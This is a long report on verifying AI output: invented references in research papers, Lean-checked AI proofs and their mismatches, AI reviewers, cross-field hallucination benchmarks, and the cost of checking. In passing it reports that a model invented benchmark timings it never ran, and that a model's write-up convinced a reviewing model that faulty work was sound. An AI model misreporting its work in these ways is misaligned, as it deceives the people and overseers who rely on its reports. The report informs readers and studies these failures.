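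Even perfect checking software would depend on the databases it searches. These often lack technical reports, theses and articles in regional journals, so a checker can flag a real source as missing. A good checker should also distinguish "not found" from "not checked", since a database may refuse a request or be out of service. Databases can also contain fakes. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper listed in Google Scholar that other authors had cited. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so their method could miss a fake that enough people had copied.

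Badalova and Mayr tested five free checkers on 104 references, 33 of which had serious problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 bad ones.

False alarms would be a much bigger problem in ordinary use, where nearly all references are real. If a journal checked 10,000 references and 50 were invented, RefChecker, at its rates in that test, would catch about 48 of the 50 but also flag about 5,000 real ones. These rates may not apply elsewhere, because the test used only three documents and counted references with faults such as a wrong venue as bad. Russinovich and colleagues also followed up unresolved references with a web search before counting them, but their one-in-twenty figure is still an estimate of likely cases, and a flag from such a tool is not proof.

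Conferences still need people to check the citations that software flags. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for manual checking, according to Naddaf and Quill.

### Does a bad reference discredit the paper?

The NeurIPS board told Goldman that the affected papers were "not necessarily invalidated". An author might have given a model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. Shmatko and colleagues point out that the conference's policy makes hallucinated citations grounds for rejection.

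Something like the board's example happened in dentistry. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the faulty citation came from a language model and didn't affect the conclusions. The journal corrected the citation.

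In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica (2026) rejects the board's reasoning. She thinks conferences should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result, because authors cite earlier work to support their claims. A commenter adds that citing a nonexistent paper amounts to admitting that none of the authors even glanced at it.

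That inference is sound for most of the fully invented references, since nobody can read a paper that doesn't exist. It is weaker for the partly corrupted ones, because the author may have read the real source before a model garbled the details. Jessica herself describes a friend who gave a model a complete, correct reference list and asked it only to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as one of its authors. The friend may have read every source they meant to cite but hadn't checked the final list.

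An experiment can be sound even when the paper reporting it cites an unread source. If a paper about image recognition cites an invented survey in its introduction, the measurements may still be good. But if a key assumption came from that survey, the results may depend on something nobody has shown. In a review article, the references may be the data. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, argue that an invented reference which directly supports a review's findings is a form of data fabrication.

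Some evidence suggests that papers with invented references have other problems. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they were probably rejecting these manuscripts for other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of hallucinated references got through moderation. In bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after publication.

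Researchers disagree about punishment. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties, partly because an author can copy a false entry from a database without using AI at all. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, consider invented references misconduct however they got into the paper, because readers who can't trust the references have little reason to trust the rest. Several computer security conferences now reject papers with invented references without review. USENIX Security 2026 rejected 21 of the 1,181 submissions in its first round for this reason. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month over fake references.

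In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis (2026) thinks the dispute reveals how many references are there for show. He quotes a colleague who called hallucinated references "very much typos" that don't change a paper's conclusions. If so, Spinellis argues, the paper didn't need those references, and journals should ask for fewer. As a technical fix, he suggests that authors embed the official record for each DOI in their paper so that software could compare the two.

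He acknowledges that this would confirm only that a source exists, not that it supports the claim. Authors who learn that a reference is fake could delete it and keep the sentence, as the lawyers in *Couvrette* did, or replace it with a real paper they haven't read, and the reference list would still pass the check.

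## AI-written proofs and research findings

A paper with a perfect reference list can still have a wrong result. In most fields, someone has to read the paper closely or repeat the work to find out. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the result if someone writes the proof in a language designed for this.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by a model it hadn't yet made public. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI considers 63% of the problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases.

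One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of that region. A computer has checked the 199-page proof. AI can therefore prove major open results, but not all of its output can be checked so easily and reliably.

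### Three withdrawals in a day

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A formula with the wrong sign looks as tidy as the correct one, so a reader has to redo the calculation to notice the error.

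Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, notes that about 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some computer-checkable code, but that none of the three withdrawn ones did.

Fatal errors came to light in three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) within a day, but nobody could have read more than a fraction of the papers by then, so 0.4% isn't their overall error rate. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. Including them raises the figure to 2.4%, and later readers may find more errors.

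The three withdrawals also came from a single mistake. Other manuscripts in the release also depend on each other. One answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether any algorithm can always determine whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the release, so a serious fault in either could invalidate it too.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the release covers 372 of them, so the 0.4% doesn't measure how often the model is right either. The count excludes whatever the model wrote about the other 3,600 or so, but a mathematician who gave it a new problem might well get a similar answer to those. To estimate an error rate for the release itself, experts would have to check a random sample of the manuscripts line by line.

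### How a program checks a proof

A formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check against the basic rules of logic, explains the mathematician Thomas Hales (Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is the software that mathematicians use most for this. The process has four steps:

1. A person or an AI model writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language. It can use definitions from Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 proved theorems.
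2. A person or a model writes the proof in the same language. The proof can cite any theorem in Mathlib instead of proving it again.
3. Lean breaks the proof into small logical steps, and a small program at its core, called the kernel, checks each one. If a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, Lean rejects the proof.
4. Anyone who doubts the kernel can export the proof and run it through a separate checker.

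This small invented example states and proves a rule from school algebra:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem square_of_difference (a b : ℤ) :
    (a - b)^2 = a^2 - 2*a*b + b^2 := by
  ring
```

The second and third lines of code are the statement that the rule holds for all whole numbers *a* and *b*. The word `ring` is the proof, and makes Lean work through the algebra. If the author had typed `- b^2` at the end by mistake, Lean would have rejected the proof, because the rule would be false. For instance, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the left side is 4 and the right side would be 2. A person skimming a 199-page paper could easily miss such a mistake.

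Formally checking a proof used to take a lot of work. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Formal checking can also expose human mistakes. AI agents at the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof took about a hundred mathematicians several decades. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formalisation exposed a problem in a published argument, and that their proof uses a different argument.

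Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false theorem. This is one reason for the separate checkers, which are possible because Lean proofs can be exported, as Lean's creator notes (de Moura 2026, in *Lean*). A formal statement that doesn't match what the paper says is a bigger worry than a bug in Lean.

### Whether the program proved the right theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The Xena post gives a Lean version that looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this version as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it, so the mistake would be discovered.

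A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem adds a condition that no numbers can meet, such as requiring *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3. The statement is then true only because it applies to no numbers, and Lean will accept a short proof of it even though that proof does not establish Fermat's theorem.

An expert can rule out a mistake in a short formal statement by reading it. The statement of the zeta function result takes nine lines of Lean and uses Mathlib's standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. But the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern.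 According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. That reasoning doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it makes the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the code covers only part of the paper. Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% of OpenAI's results had a complete Lean certificate, but this seems too high. By the Xena post's count, the code for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper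 could easily assume so.

Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. The checks the post recommended for OpenAI's release involve a lot of work, and by mid-November nobody had carried them out systematically, though the author had no reason to expect failures.

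### The Yang–Mills committee

A committee of five experts did this work for another OpenAI proof, which shows that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, exists as a precise mathematical object. The committee explains in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

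The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The result was therefore right, but Lean alone couldn't have confirmed it. The original mismatch resembled a support error, because the formal proof was valid but didn't fully support the announcement.

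This check took specialists weeks. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and hoped to finish very soon. By 25 November they had reported their findings. They had faced criticism for keeping the material private while they checked it. They still think a check before release is valuable, but decided that the physics community should set the policy. They then released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed, along with the problems they already knew about.

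The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. Lean can't detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of its main idea first. Only someone who knows the earlier work is likely to notice the omission. It can mislead readers about how much the AI contributed, and it deprives other researchers of recognition.

Mathematicians had complained about OpenAI's academic standards before. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes the researcher Fournier-Facio, who wanted the company held to the same standards as people. OpenAI replied that it already met the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. When it released the 722 manuscripts two months later, it said it would improve citations in future releases.

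### Findings that no program can certify

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, because its findings depend on events outside the text. Lean could confirm that a statistical formula follows from its assumptions, but not that a nurse read the thermometer correctly.

Suppose a model analyses an invented trial with 100 patients on a new drug and 100 on a placebo. In the data file, a 1 in the outcome column means that the patient relapsed, but the model takes it to mean that the patient recovered:

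| Group | Patients marked 1 | What the model reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 30 of 100 | 30% recovered | 30% relapsed |
| Placebo | 20 of 100 | 20% recovered | 20% relapsed |

The model concludes that the drug helps, although the patients who took it did worse. Like OpenAI's sign error, this mistake reverses the result. But a proof checker wouldn't catch it, because the arithmetic is correct and the program runs without an error message. A reviewer would need the notes that explain the data file, and would have to think to check them. İlter's first audit of references went wrong in a similar way, because the software had misread the files, which checking the arithmetic wouldn't have revealed.

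A model can also report measurements it never made, as DeepSeek v4 Pro did with its timings for the chart-drawing program. Invented timings look just like real ones in a report, so to tell them apart a checker must see the log of what the program did or rerun the test. Rerunning a test is easy for a chart-drawing program but much harder for a trial that followed patients for five years.

Even when the data are real and the calculations are correct, researchers still have to work out what the results mean. In its second experiment on programmers, METR learned by asking participants that they had withheld some of their tasks. A program could have confirmed every calculation without revealing this.

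### When another model is the reviewer

Where formal checking isn't possible, researchers can ask a second AI model to review the first one's work. This is quick, but a model's approval is much weaker evidence than Lean's. Lean's kernel checks only the formal proof, while a reviewing model also reads the surrounding explanation, which can mislead it. Greenblatt found that a model's write-up sometimes convinced a second model that faulty work was sound.

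A reviewing model can also raise false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers have a serious error, and that a reviewing model catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the sound papers:

```
Faulty papers flagged:  80% × 100 = 80
Sound papers flagged:   10% × 900 = 90
Faulty papers missed:   100 − 80  = 20
```

More than half of the 170 flagged papers are sound, so people who investigate every flag spend most of that effort on good papers. If they get tired of false alarms and stop investigating, the 80 correct warnings are of little use.

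A second reviewing model might catch some of the 20 faulty papers that the first one missed. If it also catches 80% of errors, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it should find 16 of the 20. But if both models learned the same misconception from similar training data, the second could miss all 20, and people might trust those papers more because two reviewers had approved them. The same problem arises when a reviewer shares a misconception with the model that wrote the paper.

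The two models in Masimov and colleagues' study of heart guidelines shared some mistakes, though in the known cases both flagged correct claims as errors. AI reviewers may be even worse at noticing missing material. The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes detected omissions little better than chance, and a model reviewing a paper might similarly miss a failure to credit earlier work or an unreported failed experiment.

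A reviewing model is more likely to catch errors if it gets information that isn't in the paper. In the invented drug trial, a model given only the manuscript would find two percentages and a reasonable conclusion, while one that also had the data file and its notes could discover that a 1 meant relapse.

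## How error rates compare across fields

Most studies of AI errors cover one field and count errors in their own way. HALLUHARD, the benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests the same models on law, research, medicine and code, so it comes closest to a direct comparison.

### One benchmark, four fields

Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions, 250 each for law, medicine and research, and 200 for code. Most of the legal questions came from the set that Magesh and colleagues had used to test legal research tools. A model wrote the medical questions from published guidelines and the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, half of them well known and half rarely cited. The coding questions cover four programming languages. One question asks for five Scala libraries that do a particular job.

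In each test, a model answers three questions, and another model playing the user writes the second and third as follow-ups. The tested model receives the whole conversation each time, so it can build on its own mistakes. In law, research and medicine, error rates rose as conversations went on. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions reappeared in later answers. In coding, error rates fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower, such as a request to fix one function.

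In the three text fields, models had to cite a source for each factual claim. The researchers took up to five random claims from each answer and had GPT-5-mini search for and read the sources. The first check was whether the source existed and matched the details in the citation, and the second was whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. A real court case cited with the wrong year failed the first check, and a claim that its source only partly supported failed the second. On a sample of research answers, GPT-5-mini's verdicts matched those of two human checkers 97.0% of the time on the first check and 87.9% on the second.

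For code, GPT-5-mini read the whole answer and looked only for existence errors, meaning packages, imports, functions or options that don't exist. A single error made the whole answer count as a hallucination. The function that took the median of an unsorted list would have passed, because everything it uses is real.

| Model | Law (claims) | Research (claims) | Medicine (claims) | Code (answers) |
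|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Search helped most in research and medicine, where models working from memory got most of their claims wrong. Claude's error rate in code and GPT-5.2's in law were slightly higher with search, though both differences are small enough to be chance.

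Fan and colleagues reported the two checks separately only for research questions. On those questions, search reduced failed references much more than unsupported claims, especially for GPT-5.2. The models often couldn't open PDFs of research papers, which made it hard to get the details right. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers than Claude, which cited more encyclopedias. Some of GPT-5.2's extra errors may therefore come from using sources that are harder to read, rather than from using sources less accurately.

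Search also makes checking only the references less useful. Without search, 38.6% of Claude's research claims had a bad reference and 84.0% were faulty in some way, so looking up the references would have exposed at most 46% of the faulty claims. With search, the same check would have exposed at most 24%. For GPT-5.2, that maximum fell from 37% to 12%.

### Hard questions produce high rates

Fan and colleagues chose hard questions for HALLUHARD because they wanted a test that leading models couldn't easily pass, so these figures don't mean that a third of what a good model writes about law is false. On LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics, OpenAI measured hallucination rates of around 1% for some GPT-5 models without web browsing. On HALLUHARD, also without web browsing, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode hallucinated in 46.9% of legal claims, 83.8% of medical claims and 87.3% of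 research claims.

Law has a similar gap. The legal AI company Harvey reported in *BigLaw Bench* (2024) that its assistant hallucinated in about one in 500 claims. Harvey was testing its own product, which is a reason for caution. Claude's rate in HALLUHARD was more than 150 times higher, even though the models tested there are newer, so better technology can't explain the gap. Differences in the tasks and in the definition of a hallucination must account for most of it.

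A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that obscurity matters more than subject. They asked models 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science. Some were about things that don't exist, such as a mountain called Everbriar, and others were about real but little-known things, such as the size of a painting by a minor artist. Models often declined to answer questions about invented artworks and papers but tended to guess about obscure real ones, and the subject didn't seem to make a difference.

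The experiment didn't include law, medicine or code, but the coding results fit the same explanation. GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 28.7% of answers about Python, a very widely used language, but in 62.0% for Elixir and 63.3% for Scala. Law's rates in the table may therefore be lower because its questions covered better-known material, since many resembled bar exam questions. The lower rates aren't good evidence that AI is safer in law than in medicine.

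### Newer models and the habit of guessing

Both models in the table are now out of date. The broadest test of current models across fields is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 short factual questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. One question is which county contained the farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case. Another is which version of a software library first supported a certain feature, and "1.5" counts as wrong because the full version number is 1.5.0. Models can't use any tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

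Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" from this test, but the term has an unusual meaning here:

```
hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)
```

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or an admission that it didn't know. Roughly, it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Because the rate excludes correct answers, a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half the model's answers are wrong.

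A model's hallucination rate can be very different from the share of all questions it gets wrong. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so it got about 12% of questions wrong. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate was about 57% (12 ÷ 21). Jackson and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of only 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025. But Haiku got just 16% of questions right, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong (26% of the remaining 84%). Haiku guessed less readily than Fable 5.2 but still gave nearly twice as many wrong answers. Fable 5.2 also faced a harder set of questions, because the newer version of the test dropped those that had become too easy.

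A model that knows very little can get a low error rate by declining to answer most questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third lowest, at 8%.

Different definitions can produce very different figures for the same model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2%. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI briefly changed that figure to 2% on launch day. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI had given "barely any details" of its test, not even the number of questions. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell what the 4.2% is a percentage of. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on both tests, as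 OpenAI's figure for the predecessor was 12.2%.

AA-Omniscience covers law, health and software, but Artificial Analysis doesn't publish a hallucination rate for each field. It publishes a chart that colours each model's net score from red for the worst in a field to green for the best. A law firm could use the chart to choose between models, but it doesn't show whether models do worse in law than in health. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law and software engineering, and Grok 4 did best in health. Even the underlying scores would be an uncertain guide to how the fields compare, because the test only includes questions that are hard for leading models.

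### Legal work from supplied documents

Lawyers often give a model the documents it needs instead of relying on its memory. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* tests this with 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. In one task, the model reads a company's contracts and reports which ones a takeover would affect. Artificial Analysis checks each finished document against the sources and counts "material" hallucinations, meaning ones that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

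| Model | Material hallucinations per task | Share of task requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (high effort) | 0.03 | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | 0.03 | 90.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 0.75 | 91.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (maximum effort) | 1.68 | 96.0% |

These rates are averages per document, not percentages of documents. A rate of 0.75 means about 90 material hallucinations over the 120 tasks, and some documents may have contained several. Muse Spark, a Meta model, met the largest share of the requirements of any model in the top 15 and also had the highest rate of material hallucinations. A senior lawyer checking the documents against a list of points to cover might well have preferred its work.

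GPT-6 Astra guessed on about half the facts it couldn't recall in AA-Omniscience, but it produced only about four material hallucinations in these 120 tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 came first in AA-Omniscience but produced 25 times as many material hallucinations as Astra in these tasks. A model's record on factual recall is therefore a poor guide to how faithfully it will summarise a contract, even when both tests involve law.

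Work with few hallucinations can still be poor. The best entry, a legal version of GPT-6.2 Astra, also averaged 0.03 hallucinations per task, but it scored only 20.8% for meeting every requirement without a material hallucination, because most of its documents fell short in some other way.

### From sentences to documents

According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2's reasoning mode on prompts that resembled ordinary conversations and found that 0.8% of claims were wrong, but 5.8% of responses had at least one major error.

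Clinical notes show in more detail how much the unit matters. The 191 hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found amount to 1.47% of sentences, and their 450 notes averaged about 29 sentences each. If every sentence had the same independent chance of containing a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one would be:

```
chance that one sentence is clean:     1 − 0.0147 = 0.9853
chance that all 29 are clean:          0.9853^29  ≈ 0.65
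chance of at least one hallucination:  1 − 0.65   = 35%
```

Whether this is right depends on how the errors cluster. The 191 hallucinations would affect 42% of the notes if each were in a different note, but fewer than 2% if the affected notes consisted entirely of hallucinations.

There is some evidence that the hallucinations were clustered. The researchers tried 18 set-ups with 25 notes each, and one set-up produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. In that set-up, the model first listed short facts from the consultation and then wrote the note from the list. Calculating separately for that set-up and the other 17 lowers the estimated share of notes with at least one hallucination to about 31%.

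That is almost the same as the 31.3% of notes in which Fox and colleagues' strict reviewers found an error. The match is partly luck, since Fox and colleagues also counted omissions and tested newer products. Even so, the difference in units could account for the entire gap between the two published figures, 1.47% and 31.3%.

The set-up with the fewest hallucinations produced three in 25 notes, compared with 54 for the worst set-up, although both used GPT-4. The 1.47% figure is therefore an average over good and bad ways of using one old model, a mixture no doctor would have used.

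Asgari and colleagues found about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per note, so omissions were about nine times as common. Their omission rate of 3.45% is only a little more than twice their hallucination rate because it is a share of transcript sentences, while the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences.

The researchers also concluded that their best set-ups made fewer errors than people do. However, they compared the set-ups' major errors with an earlier estimate that included minor ones, which put the average human-written note at one error and four omissions. With minor omissions included, the two best set-ups left out 3.4 and 2.2 items per note. That is still fewer than four, but the gap is smaller than the researchers' comparison suggests. The researchers had also refined their instructions over repeated trials, so the best results may not hold up on new consultations.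 They worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe, according to the affiliations in an earlier version of the paper by Asgari and colleagues.

### Putting code and text on the same footing

The same arithmetic can make HALLUHARD's figures for code and text more comparable. If each legal answer from Claude Opus 4.5 with search contained five claims, each with an independent 33% chance of being faulty, about 87% of the answers would have at least one fault, three times the 29.0% rate for code.

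That comparison is unfair to law, because the code check looked only for existence errors and the legal check also looked for support errors. Research is the one text field for which Fan and colleagues published a separate rate for failed references, so it allows a closer match:

| Model with web search | Failed references per research claim | Estimated research answers with a failed reference | Coding answers with an existence error |
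|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.0% | 30% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode | 6.4% | 28% | 15.8% |

By this rough estimate, existence errors are about as common in research answers as in code for Claude, and nearly twice as common in research answers for GPT-5.2. The research figures would be higher if answers contain more than five claims, and lower if the same bad reference is used repeatedly. They also include real papers cited with a wrong detail, which aren't pure existence errors. Still, the estimate compares similar faults in similar units, which the original percentages don't.

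A similar calculation isn't possible for errors that pass an existence check. HALLUHARD does not measure how often code runs but does the wrong thing, the error programmers complain about most.

### Which comparisons are legitimate

| Field | Study | Unit | Rate | Strictness of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, research, medicine | Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 with search | Claim | 33.0%, 29.6%, 29.2% | High: one wrong citation detail or partial support is enough to fail |
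| Code | Fan and colleagues, same model | Answer | 29.0% | Narrow: only invented packages, functions and options count |
| Law | Magesh and colleagues, LexisNexis and Westlaw tools | Answer | 17% and 33% | High: any false statement or unsupportive citation counts |
| Law | Artificial Analysis, top 15 entries | Hallucinations per task | 0.03 to 1.68 | Lenient: only errors that would mislead on substance count |
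| Six fields combined | Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra | Question not answered correctly | 51% | High: short answers must match closely |
| Clinical notes | Asgari and colleagues | Sentence | 1.47% | Two doctors per note, with a senior doctor to settle disagreements |
| Clinical notes | Fox and colleagues | Note | 31.3% | Reviewers rejected any suspected error they could defend |
| Published biomedical papers | Zhao and colleagues | Reference | 0.27% | Narrow: only the rise in untraceable titles counts |
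| Code | METR | Patch that passed its tests | About half | High: maintainers could reject for style as well as faults |

The safest comparisons are within one test, such as between two models on the same questions or between one model with and without search. Using the same tasks doesn't make results comparable if the testers change the procedure. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both run Harvey's legal benchmark, but Vals AI made some changes and warns that its results aren't comparable with those of Artificial Analysis.

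We can reasonably compare error rates in law, research and medicine within HALLUHARD, but the conclusions apply only to its questions. Fan and colleagues chose those questions to be difficult, and comparing the fields themselves would require questions that represent what lawyers, researchers and doctors ask.

Error rates from different studies must use the same unit to be comparable, but that alone is not enough. Harvey found an error rate of 0.2% when it counted claims in legal answers, while Fan and colleagues, who also counted claims, found 33%. Fox and colleagues changed one instruction to the reviewing model, and the share of notes counted as faulty rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A difference between two fields means little if a change in the reviewer's instructions could produce one as large.

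The rates also come from different stages of the work. HALLUHARD measures what a model writes before anyone has checked it, METR's figure covers code that has passed automated tests, and the figure for biomedical papers covers references that authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to correct. The gap between the 7.0% of Claude's research claims with failed references and the 0.27% rate for references in published papers is weak evidence that reviewers catch invented references, because people chose most of the published references without any help from a model.

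## What checking costs and who pays

Two tools with the same error rate can differ greatly in value, because some errors take seconds to find and others take days. The time needed depends mainly on what the checker has to do. The table lists five kinds of check, roughly from quickest to slowest, with an invented example from each field.

| Check | Code | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
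| Run a program | Run the tests on a new function | Compare a brief's quotations with the text of the opinions | Compare a dose with the drug's permitted range | Run a formal proof through Lean |
| Look up whether a source exists | Find a library in the official package index | Find a case in a legal database | Find a guideline on the health body's website | Find a paper by its DOI |
| Read the source for support | Read the manual to see what a function does | Read a case to see what the court decided | Read a trial to see which patients it enrolled | Read a paper to see what it measured |
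| Redo the work | Write the function again and compare the results | Research whether accepting late rent prevents an eviction | Read the whole patient record to see what a summary left out | Analyse the trial's data again |
| Reconstruct an event nobody recorded | Find out what a customer asked for in a meeting | Find out what a client said on the phone | Find out whether a patient mentioned losing weight | Find out how a technician prepared a sample |

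Every field has errors that are easy to check and errors that are hard to check. The free fact-checking Willison describes therefore covers only part of programming, and parts of law, medicine and research have something similar. In law, Princeton CITP points out that a database lookup is enough to find a case that doesn't exist or a citation whose name and number belong to different cases. To check a quotation, a page reference or a description of the ruling, someone needs the opinion itself.

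The order has exceptions. Checking a very large formal proof can require an expensive computer, and rewriting a short function may take less time than reading its manual.

### How long checks take

Few studies report how long it takes to read sources. In one, by Fan and colleagues, two annotators spent about ten hours on some 120 research claims. It is unclear from the paper whether they spent ten hours each or ten in total, so each annotator took either about five minutes or about two and a half per claim. At those speeds, a reviewer would need roughly two to four hours for a paper with 51 references, the average in Zhao and colleagues' biomedical sample, even if each reference supported only one claim.

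*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial at a hospital in Kyoto. Seventeen eye doctors wrote a discharge summary and a referral for each of six simulated patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine wrote from scratch with similar templates.

Doctors took a little over seven minutes to write a summary from scratch and about 59 seconds less with a draft. A referral took them just under three minutes from scratch, and a draft added about 53 seconds. Both differences could be due to chance, but the order of the tasks may explain the contrast. The doctors wrote each referral straight after the same patient's summary, so they already knew the record and had little left to write, but those with a draft still had to read it.

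The extra reading improved the documents. Specialists who didn't know how each document had been produced rated the edited drafts above the doctors' own work in most respects, and rated the unedited drafts lowest. The trial used a small model from early 2025. A newer model's drafts might need fewer corrections, but a doctor would still have to read them.

Summaries of long records are harder to check. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a simulated patient record, while GPT-4 summarised one in 16 seconds. A clinician who wants to know what the summary left out still has to read the full record. According to *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, clinicians who have never met the patient may also struggle to tell a rare but true detail from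 a model's mistake.

Linking each statement to its source can help. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a pilot study in which doctors who relied on linked summaries often reviewed charts faster, with no loss of accuracy. But links can't help doctors find information that the summary omits.

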